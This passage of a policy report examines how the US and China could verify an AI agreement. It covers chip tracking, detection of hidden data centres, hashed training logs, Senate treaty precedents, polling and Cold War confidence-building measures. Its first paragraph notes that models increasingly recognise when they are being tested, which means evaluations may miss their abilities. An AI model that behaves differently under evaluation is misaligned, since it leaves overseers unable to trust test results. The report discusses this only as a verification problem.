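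A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If Beijing gave notice that a system had crossed a threshold, it could prove this by letting inspectors watch the system do the task, but if it said that none of its systems had, inspectors could test every declared model and still be unsure.

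| What a state declares | How inspectors could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their owners | Ask to see chips picked at random from factory records | Smuggled chips, and chips from factories that withhold their records |
| Data centres | Visits, satellite images and electricity use | Small or disguised sites |
| Large training runs | Repeat random parts of the run, and compare it with records of power use and data traffic | Runs on chips that nobody declared |
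| Test results | Run the same tests on the declared model in a sealed computer | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out, and models that the state keeps back |

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks alone. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. With several layers in place, a cheater who got past one would still have to get past the others.

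The technical layers of verification are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The record of chip security supports this view. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Separate sensors would avoid some of the weaknesses of features built into chips, but precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of them, one for every chip. Methods that rely on people could start much sooner. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini models, and any of them could have reported a violation. This protection will weaken as AI systems do more of the work and developers need fewer people.

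Most of the engineering for verification could begin under a modest accord. American and Chinese specialists could design a power sensor together, take samples apart to look for hidden functions and try to fool it in a test cluster, without either government declaring any chips. If they wait until a strict treaty is being negotiated, the lack of equipment could delay verification as much as the lack of a chip inventory.

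### A limit on computing power

A limit on computing power may avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would not have to know what any model can do. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors would need only a declaration of ownership and some assurance that there were no large hidden clusters to check a cap on the number of chips a country owns. They would not have to see any models, code or test results.

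The ownership list is still a capability disclosure, though one of the less sensitive kinds. Baker and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though the information could have helped an enemy choose targets.

Could the two governments skip even the ownership list, as Washington and Moscow did in 1972? *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out the smallest data centre that outsiders can detect, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

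- About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts of power and need tall cooling towers or large chiller plants. The whole facility fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small rarely has such equipment.
- About 1,000 H100s can manage with air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels.
- About 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

In one trial, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

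These figures apply when nobody is trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each and conclude that inspectors should track chips rather than look for buildings.

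Outsiders already know roughly who owns most of the world's advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. But Epoch's catalogue of individual data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the total. The catalogue was meant to cover only large, visible sites, so a government that searched harder would find more.

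A ban on building data centres larger than 100,000 H100s could probably work without declarations, as the missile freeze did. A ban on training models above a certain size would need declarations, because satellites show that a data centre exists but not what it is doing. The strictest proposals would need them too, since the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find is about 600 times larger than MIRI's proposed limit of 16 chips.

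Checks on computing power also become less useful as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Even at the slowest rate in Barnett's MIRI paper, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would, in a little over two years, take 10,000, which is the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. At the fastest rate, the same drop would take about seven months.

Research is even easier to hide. Scher cites a study of the technical improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. He also reports that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. As a partial safeguard, inspectors at the big clusters could watch for unfamiliar training methods and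 ask where they came from.

Chip counts can mislead in other ways. If the White House is right that Moonshot used chips in Thailand, a list of chips on Chinese territory would have omitted them. A company that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model also gets more capability from each chip than the count suggests. And a cluster's size doesn't show whether a model trained there is good at biology or hacking.

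Baker and colleagues accept that limiting chips cannot hold back an ability forever. They see the purpose of verification as watching the most advanced models closely enough for defenders to prepare before the same abilities spread. To do that, governments have to know what those models can do. Over the next few years, a limit on computing power could replace capability disclosure for the very largest projects. After that, governments would learn less from chip counts, so they would need test results more.

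### Building the list late

If the two governments decided in 2029 that they wanted a strict limit after all, they could still reconstruct much of what they did not declare in 2026. Data centres leave a record in permits, invoices and archived satellite images. Chips leave purchase records, and Scher and colleagues think even classified government programmes will have bought theirs through a traceable channel at some point.

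Delay would still make the work harder. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. They can learn about chips sold before then only from owners' declarations or from that search. Baker and colleagues quote an estimate that Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024. If tracking began in 2029, inspectors would have several more years of production to look for. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could confirm the locations of many existing chips afterwards, but call this a challenge.

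Training runs are much harder to reconstruct, because usually only the developer has the evidence. The IAEA had a similar problem in 1994, when North Korea began unloading fuel rods from a reactor and the agency needed to select and measure particular rods to work out the reactor's history. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a warning from Hans Blix, the agency's director general, that this opportunity would be "lost within days" and that without it the agency could not verify how much plutonium the country had produced. A developer that deletes its training logs and the intermediate versions of a model destroys the same sort of evidence. Inspectors could examine the current model but could not establish how it was trained or how many others there had been.

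If neither side keeps records, inspectors could start checking once an agreement took effect but could learn little about anything earlier. A state might have secretly trained a dangerous model the year before and kept it. The other state would then be agreeing to stop without knowing how capable its rival's models already were.

Governments could reduce this loss now, at little cost and without telling each other anything. Scher suggests that high-risk developers keep records of important activities and give selected ones to inspectors on request. He expects companies to accept this more readily than permanent auditors in their offices, though it provides weaker evidence. One version uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can recover the contents from the code. If a Chinese developer deposited the code for its 2026 training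 logs with both governments and opened the logs in 2029, inspectors could recalculate the code, and a match would show that nobody had changed the logs since the deposit.

The code would prove the age of the logs but not their accuracy, and a developer could leave out a secret run. But a developer that falsified its logs would have to do so in 2026, before it knew what inspectors would ask or what other evidence they would have. In time, hardware could make the logs more reliable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes devices that would issue receipts while a model is training. Inspectors might later use the receipts to confirm a model's design or whether its developer had used a particular training method, but only if the devices were installed during the run.

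Baker and colleagues calculate that one month's storage of the text users exchange with a large model costs on the order of 0.01 percent as much as producing that text. On the same assumptions, keeping it for five years would cost about 1 percent as much. Privacy is a bigger difficulty than the cost of storage, because the text may include medical or classified information. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping it for only a few days, which would be long enough for inspectors already at work but would leave nothing for anyone who wanted to write a list in 2029. Training logs and test results contain fewer personal details, so developers could keep them for longer.

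A mutual promise to keep records would be a practice commitment, so even a modest accord could include one, but neither government's September list does. Washington also has fewer records of its own than it might have had, because Trump ended the requirement that developers report large training runs.

### What China already declares

Chinese officials have decades of experience with formal declarations and foreign inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare relevant industrial plants and open them to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. China says it has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other member. Its State Council Information Office counts 701 inspections between 1997, when the convention took effect, and the end of 2024, or about 25 a year. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial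 sites.

China also lists other reports in the 2025 white paper. It has sent the United Nations a report on its military spending every year since 2007, and it regularly reports to the UN register of conventional arms transfers. It has submitted six national reports under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, registers the objects it launches into space, and has joined the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to information and sites. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which of its civilian facilities the IAEA may inspect.

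These declarations suggest the terms on which Beijing is willing to disclose information. China makes them to international bodies, under rules that apply to many countries, and they cover a weapon it has renounced, civilian industry or broad totals. None of them requires China to declare how many nuclear warheads it has or where they are. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, interprets the white paper's call for voluntary transparency as leaving transparency to each state's discretion, and notes that the white paper contains no figure for the size of China's own arsenal, no ceiling on it and no offer of verification.

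Beijing does support verification in agreements that would bind everyone, or that would bind others first. The white paper calls for a legally binding addition to the Biological Weapons Convention with "an effective verification mechanism", and for a verifiable ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. It says the countries with the largest arsenals should verifiably reduce them before the rest join. The Arms Control Association's commentators think Beijing uses this last principle to avoid serious negotiations.

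Commercial AI has more in common with the chemical industry than with nuclear forces. Companies own most of the large clusters, the same equipment has harmless and dangerous uses, and a rule could apply to every country's firms. Requiring companies to declare large clusters to an international body would therefore follow the chemical-industry precedent, which Beijing knows best. There is much less precedent for China declaring anything directly to Washington. In September 2024 China gave relevant countries advance notice of a long-range missile launch into the Pacific, but its only standing agreement on such notices listed in the white paper is with Russia.

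The American position is almost the reverse of Beijing's. Washington spent decades exchanging data with Moscow directly, and Trump rejects international control of AI. An AI declaration would have to overcome Beijing's reluctance to report to a rival and Washington's reluctance to report to an international body. One possible compromise is a small technical body that the two governments staff jointly. It would not need the UN, and neither government would have to report to the other alone.

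Routine chemical inspections go to plants that a country has declared, so they test whether its list is correct but not whether it is complete. To check for undeclared sites, any member of the convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever made such a demand. China's 701 inspections are good evidence that it will admit inspectors to sites it has declared, but they don't show how it would respond to a request to inspect one it hasn't.

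## What is lost in US political support

An agreement that inspectors can check is also easier for an American president to defend in the Senate. Critics of modest accords argue that Americans, and Congress above all, will not back or keep a deal with China that rests on China's word. Even an accord that never goes to a vote needs political support to last, because Congress can refuse to fund it and a new president can ignore it.

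The claim is about verification more than disclosure. It supports including disclosure only if senators want checks that satellites and published models cannot provide.

### What the Senate has accepted

A president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present approve it, so 34 senators can block one even if all 100 vote. The table shows what the Senate did with seven arms agreements.

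| Agreement | Means of checking | Outcome in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Each side's own satellites and sensors | Approved 88–2 in August 1972 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None, beyond a complaint to the UN Security Council | Approved unanimously in December 1974 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Seismic instruments; from 1990, measurements at the test site | Approved 98–0 in September 1990 |
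| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Lists of missiles and inspections | Approved 93–5 in May 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declarations and inspections | Approved 74–26 in April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | A worldwide sensor network and inspections | Rejected 48–51 in October 1999 |
| New START, 2010 | Data exchanges and inspections | Approved 71–26 in December 2010 |

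The Threshold Test Ban Treaty fits the critics' claim best. Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974, and it banned underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried those waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test could look larger than it was. To correct for this, each side was to give the other geological data and the true size of a few past tests, but only when they ratified the treaty, and the Senate had not voted.

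Ronald Reagan's administration accused Moscow of probably violating the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and demanded better checks. In 1988 American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear test at the other's site, and in June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol allowing such measurements for larger tests. The Senate approved the treaty three months later, 16 years after Nixon had signed it.

Both governments had said they would keep to the limit in the meantime. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found the evidence on Soviet tests consistent with that promise. The limit seems to have held for 16 years without ratification, but because the data was missing, Washington argued over violations that probably never happened.

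The 1987 missile treaty passed easily, but Senate leaders delayed the final debate until American and Soviet officials settled a dispute over what inspectors could examine.

The 1999 vote is harder to reconcile with the claim. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty came with plans for more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, far more than the 1972 missile treaty had, yet it did not win even a majority. Opponents said the network could miss small tests, but also that the United States might one day need to test again to be sure its own warheads worked. Better monitoring would not have answered the second objection. All but four Republicans voted against the treaty, which President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, had signed.

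The Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention even though it provided for no inspections. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the United States gave up nothing it still wanted. The Senate took more than two years to approve the convention, mainly because of a dispute over whether a related treaty covered tear gas and herbicides. The Soviet Union went on to break the convention in secret, and senators who remember that have a reason not to approve another agreement without inspections.

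Congress has also declined to rely on China's assurances alone. In a White House toast in January 1984, Premier Zhao Ziyang said that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration relied partly on such assurances when it signed a civilian nuclear trade agreement with Beijing in July 1985. Congress let the agreement take effect but barred exports under it until the president certified, among other things, that China had supplied more information about its policies on the spread of nuclear weapons. No president did so until Clinton in January 1998, so the trade could not start for more than 12 years.

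These cases suggest a narrower rule than the one critics claim. Senators have accepted unverified promises that required little of the United States. They have wanted verification when an agreement limited weapons that Americans valued or gave a rival something useful, though each side's own satellites were sometimes enough. Good verification has not saved a treaty that one political party opposed for other reasons.

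### Agreements that Congress does not vote on

The United States and the Soviet Union made many of their Cold War risk-reduction agreements without a Senate vote, including the 1963 hotline, the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches. A president seeking an accord with China can choose among four legal routes.

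| Route | Who has to approve | What a later president must do to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Give the notice the treaty requires, often six months |
| Agreement approved by law | A majority in both houses of Congress | Usually give notice |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | Usually give notice |
| Non-binding statement | The president alone | Nothing |

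The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars officials from obliging the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with a further law. Nixon therefore sent the 1972 freeze on long-range missiles to both houses of Congress, which approved it by joint resolution.

A binding promise never to let AI choose military targets without a human would probably need the same approval. Bessent's account of Shenzhen describes nothing binding, so the law does not apply to it. It is less clear whether a cap on computing power would need approval, because a company's data centre is not an armament in the ordinary sense, though a Pentagon cluster might be. A president could probably promise a threshold notice alone, because it limits nothing.

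Since 2023 the secretary of state has had to send Congress the texts of new international agreements every month. The duty also covers non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy or that the leaders of the relevant committees ask about in writing. It excludes non-binding instruments concluded under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

The September commitments on dialogue and an incident channel look like text that Congress should receive. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication may fall under the exclusion. It is doubtful whether the Shenzhen commitment counts as an instrument, since neither government has published an agreed text.

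Some advocates see avoiding a vote as an advantage. Kühn and Williams want an approach that "avoids the legal aspects of US partisan haggling", and cite the reductions in short-range nuclear weapons that Washington and Moscow announced in parallel at the end of the Cold War. Avoiding a vote lets the president act faster but makes the commitments less durable.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had some of the most intrusive inspections any country has accepted, but they did not win over its opponents in Congress or keep the United States in the deal. Barack Obama's administration treated it as a set of political commitments, not a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders, warning that the next president could revoke a deal Congress had not approved. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 they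 needed. Donald Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

Presidents can also withdraw from treaties the Senate has approved. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump took it out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Both treaties required six months' notice, which gave allies and Congress time to object and the other side time to prepare. A president could end the AI dialogue without notice by no longer sending people to it, as happened to the Geneva channel.

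The standing of the Lima statement on nuclear weapons is also uncertain. In September 2026, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey asked Trump to get a commitment from Xi that humans would control nuclear launch decisions, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Xi had affirmed this with Biden less than two years earlier. Lieu and Markey may have doubted the statement or only wanted Trump to renew it, but they did not treat it as settled.

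### What the polls asked

ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) comes closest to the question. Morning Consult conducted it for ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, surveying 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May, just before Trump's visit to Beijing. Of those voters, 77 percent supported his negotiating an AI agreement with China, 9 percent opposed it and 14 percent were unsure.

The wording strongly favoured a yes. Respondents were told that Trump could force China "to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence", that the dangers included terrorists building biological weapons, and that America would set the global standard. Nobody has offered Washington such a deal. Still, the result shows that Republican voters do not object to an AI agreement with Beijing on principle, at least if Trump makes it. Independent audits of American companies had the support of 85 percent of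 these voters, but the survey had no question about checks on China.

An earlier survey did ask about enforcement, though not about China. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. After reading arguments on both sides, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent) barely differed. But majorities also found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that the United States would be restricting itself while enemies went ahead. The question asked about the ban and the agency together, so it is unclear how much support enforcement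 added.

The most direct figure on trust in China comes from a poll conducted in 2024 or earlier by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group. It found that 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI. General opinion of China remains poor. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports that 28 percent of Americans called China an enemy and another 32 percent called it unfriendly in the Economist/YouGov poll of 20–23 November 2026, taken just after the Shenzhen meeting. In May the figures were 21 and 33 percent.

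Surveys on slowing AI down have had mixed results. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters, surveyed on 3–7 April, preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. A Politico poll in September found that 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that Americans were split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce the risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Both surveys asked about American rules that China might not match, a situation that a mutual agreement is meant to avoid.

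No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether they would support an AI agreement with China that inspectors could check but oppose one that inspectors could not. The critics' claim that voters would make this distinction is therefore a reasonable guess based on general distrust of China.

### What members of Congress said

Several groups in Congress asked Trump for an AI agreement before the September summit, but only one is on record as making verification a condition. On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen called for a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models. Their letter asked for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The senators compared the task with Soviet–American arms control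 and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Their 17 votes are half of the 34 that could block a treaty and about a quarter of the 67 needed to pass one.

House members asked for less. Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to Rubio and Bessent on 18 September, complaining that the two countries had "no reliable means to inform one another of or jointly address risks". According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' announcement, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), the signers wanted shared standards and red lines, a crisis channel that would also carry reports of "anomalous events", and talks between researchers. The announcement does not mention verification. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, asked for closer coordination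 with China on testing and incident reporting, and for consequences when AI-enabled cyberattacks target American infrastructure. A modest accord could include all of this except the red lines and the penalties, and the September list already promised a dialogue and an incident channel.

Xi faced criticism in Washington mostly over issues other than capability disclosure. ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes complaints from both parties about Taiwan, Iran, trade and human rights, and says lawmakers have long found "little downside" to a hawkish tone on China. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he would have advised Trump not to invite Xi, although he hoped for some progress on AI.

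Republican senator Steve Daines praised the Trump–Xi summit for bringing stability. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, said Trump was rolling out the red carpet "in return for China breaking nearly every trade promise it has made" (IANS, *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*, 2026). Members of both parties were asking what the visit had accomplished (Reed, *Lawmakers raise concerns about China as Trump hosts Chinese President Xi*, 2026).

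Wyden came closest of them to making the critics' argument, but he was talking about farm goods and rare earths. If China keeps its AI commitments no better than he thinks it keeps its trade promises, his party will find those commitments easy to attack. So far, leaving out capability disclosure has lost Trump little support in Congress that he would otherwise have kept.

After Shenzhen, Bessent listed the commitment on military AI among the trip's major achievements, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. The commitment gave Congress no text to approve, amend or reject. Supporters of the accord can count that as an advantage for now, but it also means no member of Congress would have a vote to defend if a later president dropped the commitment.

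### What Americans would have to reveal

Disclosure would be mutual, so senators who wanted to know what Chinese AI can do would have to let Beijing learn something about American AI. An accord that included disclosure might therefore lose more support than it gained.

In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens on 18–22 May, 10 percent said American companies should share artificial intelligence research with Chinese companies, 53 percent said they should not and 36 percent were unsure. Thirty-nine percent said companies should share medical research, so the objection to sharing AI research goes beyond dislike of working with China. Part of the reason may be that majorities across the political spectrum think Chinese firms are intertwined with the Chinese military, as American Compass, a conservative think tank, found when it surveyed 1,000 Americans in May.

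People might answer differently if a pollster explained that a threshold notice contains no research, but an opponent in a Senate debate would be unlikely to explain this.

Allegations of copying have made disclosure more sensitive. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and those agencies are part of the government that would send notices to Beijing. A developer that believes a Chinese rival has trained on its model's answers will not want the rival's government to learn which dangerous ability its model has just reached, even if the notice includes no name or method. Amodei has already refused to let a Chinese think tank use one of Anthropic's models.

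Democrats who want an agreement also want to protect the American lead. Elizabeth Warren signed Van Hollen's letter, and on the same day she joined Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim at a press conference on Trump's meeting with Xi, where the senators warned against loosening chip export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren's two positions are compatible, but a declaration of American computing power would make them harder to reconcile.

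The US government is secretive about AI at home too. Its program for testing advanced models before release is voluntary, and in early November the technology news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. If Congress cannot learn how the government tests American models, its members are unlikely to accept that Beijing should learn the results. The secrecy also weakens any US demand that China be more open.

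The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to release a company's confidential information without legal authority, so sending Beijing a named company's test scores would require the company's consent or a new law. A notice that left out the company's name and the scores would probably require neither.

Since 2011 Congress has also barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China without special authorisation. That year Congress's auditors found that the science office broke the ban by spending about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials. Michael Kratsios, who now heads the office, is one of Trump's main officials on AI. Congress could easily impose a similar ban on the commerce department's AI testers.

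Some arithmetic shows how much mutual disclosure would have to win over. Suppose 50 senators would approve an AI treaty without disclosure. If adding disclosure won half of the 50 opponents and lost one in five of the supporters, the treaty would have

50 + 25 − 10 = 65 votes,

two short of the 67 it needs. Disclosure would have gained far more votes than it lost, and the treaty would still fail. An executive agreement avoids this sum, but it also loses the main political benefit that critics expect from disclosure, a vote that commits both parties.

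Public misunderstanding could work in favour of disclosure. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36 percent of American adults thought that China was ahead of the United States in developing AI, and only 12 percent thought the reverse. People who believe that China leads have good reason to want to trade American secrets for Chinese ones. Senators who follow the subject, however, know that American models are ahead, as Daines said in September, and would see that Washington would usually be the one sending notices.

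Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89 percent supported requiring companies to publicly release the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Chinese officials can read whatever American companies publish, so Beijing would learn more from such a rule than from a threshold notice. A president could therefore lose less support by backing publication at home and asking China to match it than by proposing a confidential notice to Beijing. But a published warning reaches criminals as soon as it reaches governments, so a company might have to delay it until defences were ready, when the other government would need it least.

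## Whether modest accords have led to stronger ones

Supporters of modest accords argue that an undemanding first agreement gets two rivals used to dealing with each other, so that they can later accept inspections, exchanges of data or limits. There are nine precedents for testing this claim, five from the Cold War and four between the United States and China. None originally obliged a government to disclose what its weapons could do.

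### American and Soviet agreements on accidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by telegram. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled praying that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office (Ruhl). In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement, which connected them by transatlantic cable and radio (Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*). It did not require either side to share any particular information. They first used the line in 1967, during the Six-Day War, and Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election (Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*).

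The hotline worked as its designers intended, but there is little sign that it led to stronger agreements. The partial test ban that followed was probably due more to fear after the Cuban missile crisis than to the hotline, as McGuire's account suggests.

The 1971 *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State) was more specific. Each government must notify the other immediately if an accident might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war, or if its warning systems detect unidentified objects that could create such a risk. It must also give notice before launching a missile beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The agreement left out the number, type and performance of the missiles.

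*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the launch notices later grew into capability disclosure. In 1988 the two governments agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range missile from land or submarine, including the launch and impact areas. The START I treaty of 1991 added the type of missile to the notices and gave each side access to the measurements that the other's missiles transmitted during test flights, such as speed, acceleration and the performance of each stage. The move from simple warnings to data on missile performance had taken 20 years.

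In 2000 Washington and Moscow tried to go further, agreeing to open a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from the two countries' early-warning systems. It never opened, partly because of disputes over American missile defence, legal liability and taxes. Launch notices under the 1988 agreement have continued, even though Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023. Russia reportedly notified Washington in November 2024 before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail because the two sides' security interests differ.

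The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with a more frequent danger. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other and made threatening manoeuvres. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying dangerously low over the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* off Norway. The agreement prohibits simulated attacks and other harassment and requires notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. As the Federation of American Scientists notes, it does not affect the size or weaponry of either navy.

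Both navies mostly kept to it. The number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo (2012). In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said the number was still far below the level of the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations were much worse by then than in 1972, so détente alone cannot explain the fall.

The annual review meetings are a large part of the explanation. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how they survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy recorded eight incidents in just over two weeks involving the *Harlan County*, a landing ship sent to observe a Soviet exercise. Officials in Washington considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and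 that postponing it might let Moscow claim the Americans had breached the agreement.

The Americans went but refused the usual lavish entertainment. When the Soviet delegation came to Washington in 1981, they took it to the Smithsonian and a home and garden shop, whereas the 1979 visitors had toured New York and Newport. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, it stopped, and that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.

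In 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union extended their Incidents at Sea Agreement to protect non-military ships, and dozens of other countries have since copied it. But after more than 50 years, the agreement still requires no disclosure about the ships themselves.

### From exercise notices to inspections

In 1975 the United States, Canada and 33 European countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, which asked them to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. The superpowers did not really want the notices. According to Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, neutral European states pushed for them because they resented being excluded from the arms talks between the two alliances. The commitment was not legally binding or subject to inspection, and inviting observers was optional.

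Both sides tried to give as little notice as they could. NATO had announced seven exercises by January 1976, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard (1976)), while an internal report by NATO (1975) recorded that the Eastern countries had not yet announced any major ones. But Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, cites declassified cables in which American officials looked for ways to avoid giving notice of their own exercises. They considered calling Reforger, a large deployment of American troops to Europe, a "movement" instead of a "manoeuvre".

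In September 1981 the Soviet Union held a huge exercise, Zapad 81. NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981) records a dispute over whether the Soviet notice of the exercise was complete. In January 1984 Ronald Reagan told Congress that Moscow was violating the Final Act (Reagan Library, 1984).

Even incomplete notices gave NATO some information. *Undermining a measure of confidence* (Hughes 2021), a study of NATO's reactions to Soviet and Russian exercises from 1980 to 2017, found that apparent breaches of the notice rules worried the alliance more than the size of the exercises or the forces in them. A breach suggested that Moscow did not feel bound by rules, which made its intentions look worse.

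The next round of negotiations, held in Madrid from 1980 to 1983, took up the weaknesses in the Helsinki rules while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan and Poland was under martial law. Diplomats agreed that new measures must be verifiable and cover Soviet territory as far as the Urals, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. The conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, and for 18 months the two sides argued about its purpose. The Soviet Union mainly wanted declarations, a position close to China's today, while NATO wanted concrete measures.

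In late summer 1986, the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev gave way on inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reports that the Soviet Union had never before given a foreign power an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1990–92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days, from 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
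| Foreign observers | Optional | Compulsory above 17,000 troops | Compulsory above 13,000 troops |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check the data |
| Data on forces | None | None | Regular exchange |
| Limits on large exercises | None | Above 40,000 troops only if announced a year ahead | One above 40,000 troops every two years |

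This is the best precedent for supporters of modest accords. Optional notice of military exercises became compulsory, with inspections, within 11 years, and governments began sharing data on their forces four years later. The new rules still had a loophole, because a government that ordered an exercise without warning its own troops did not have to announce it until it began.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

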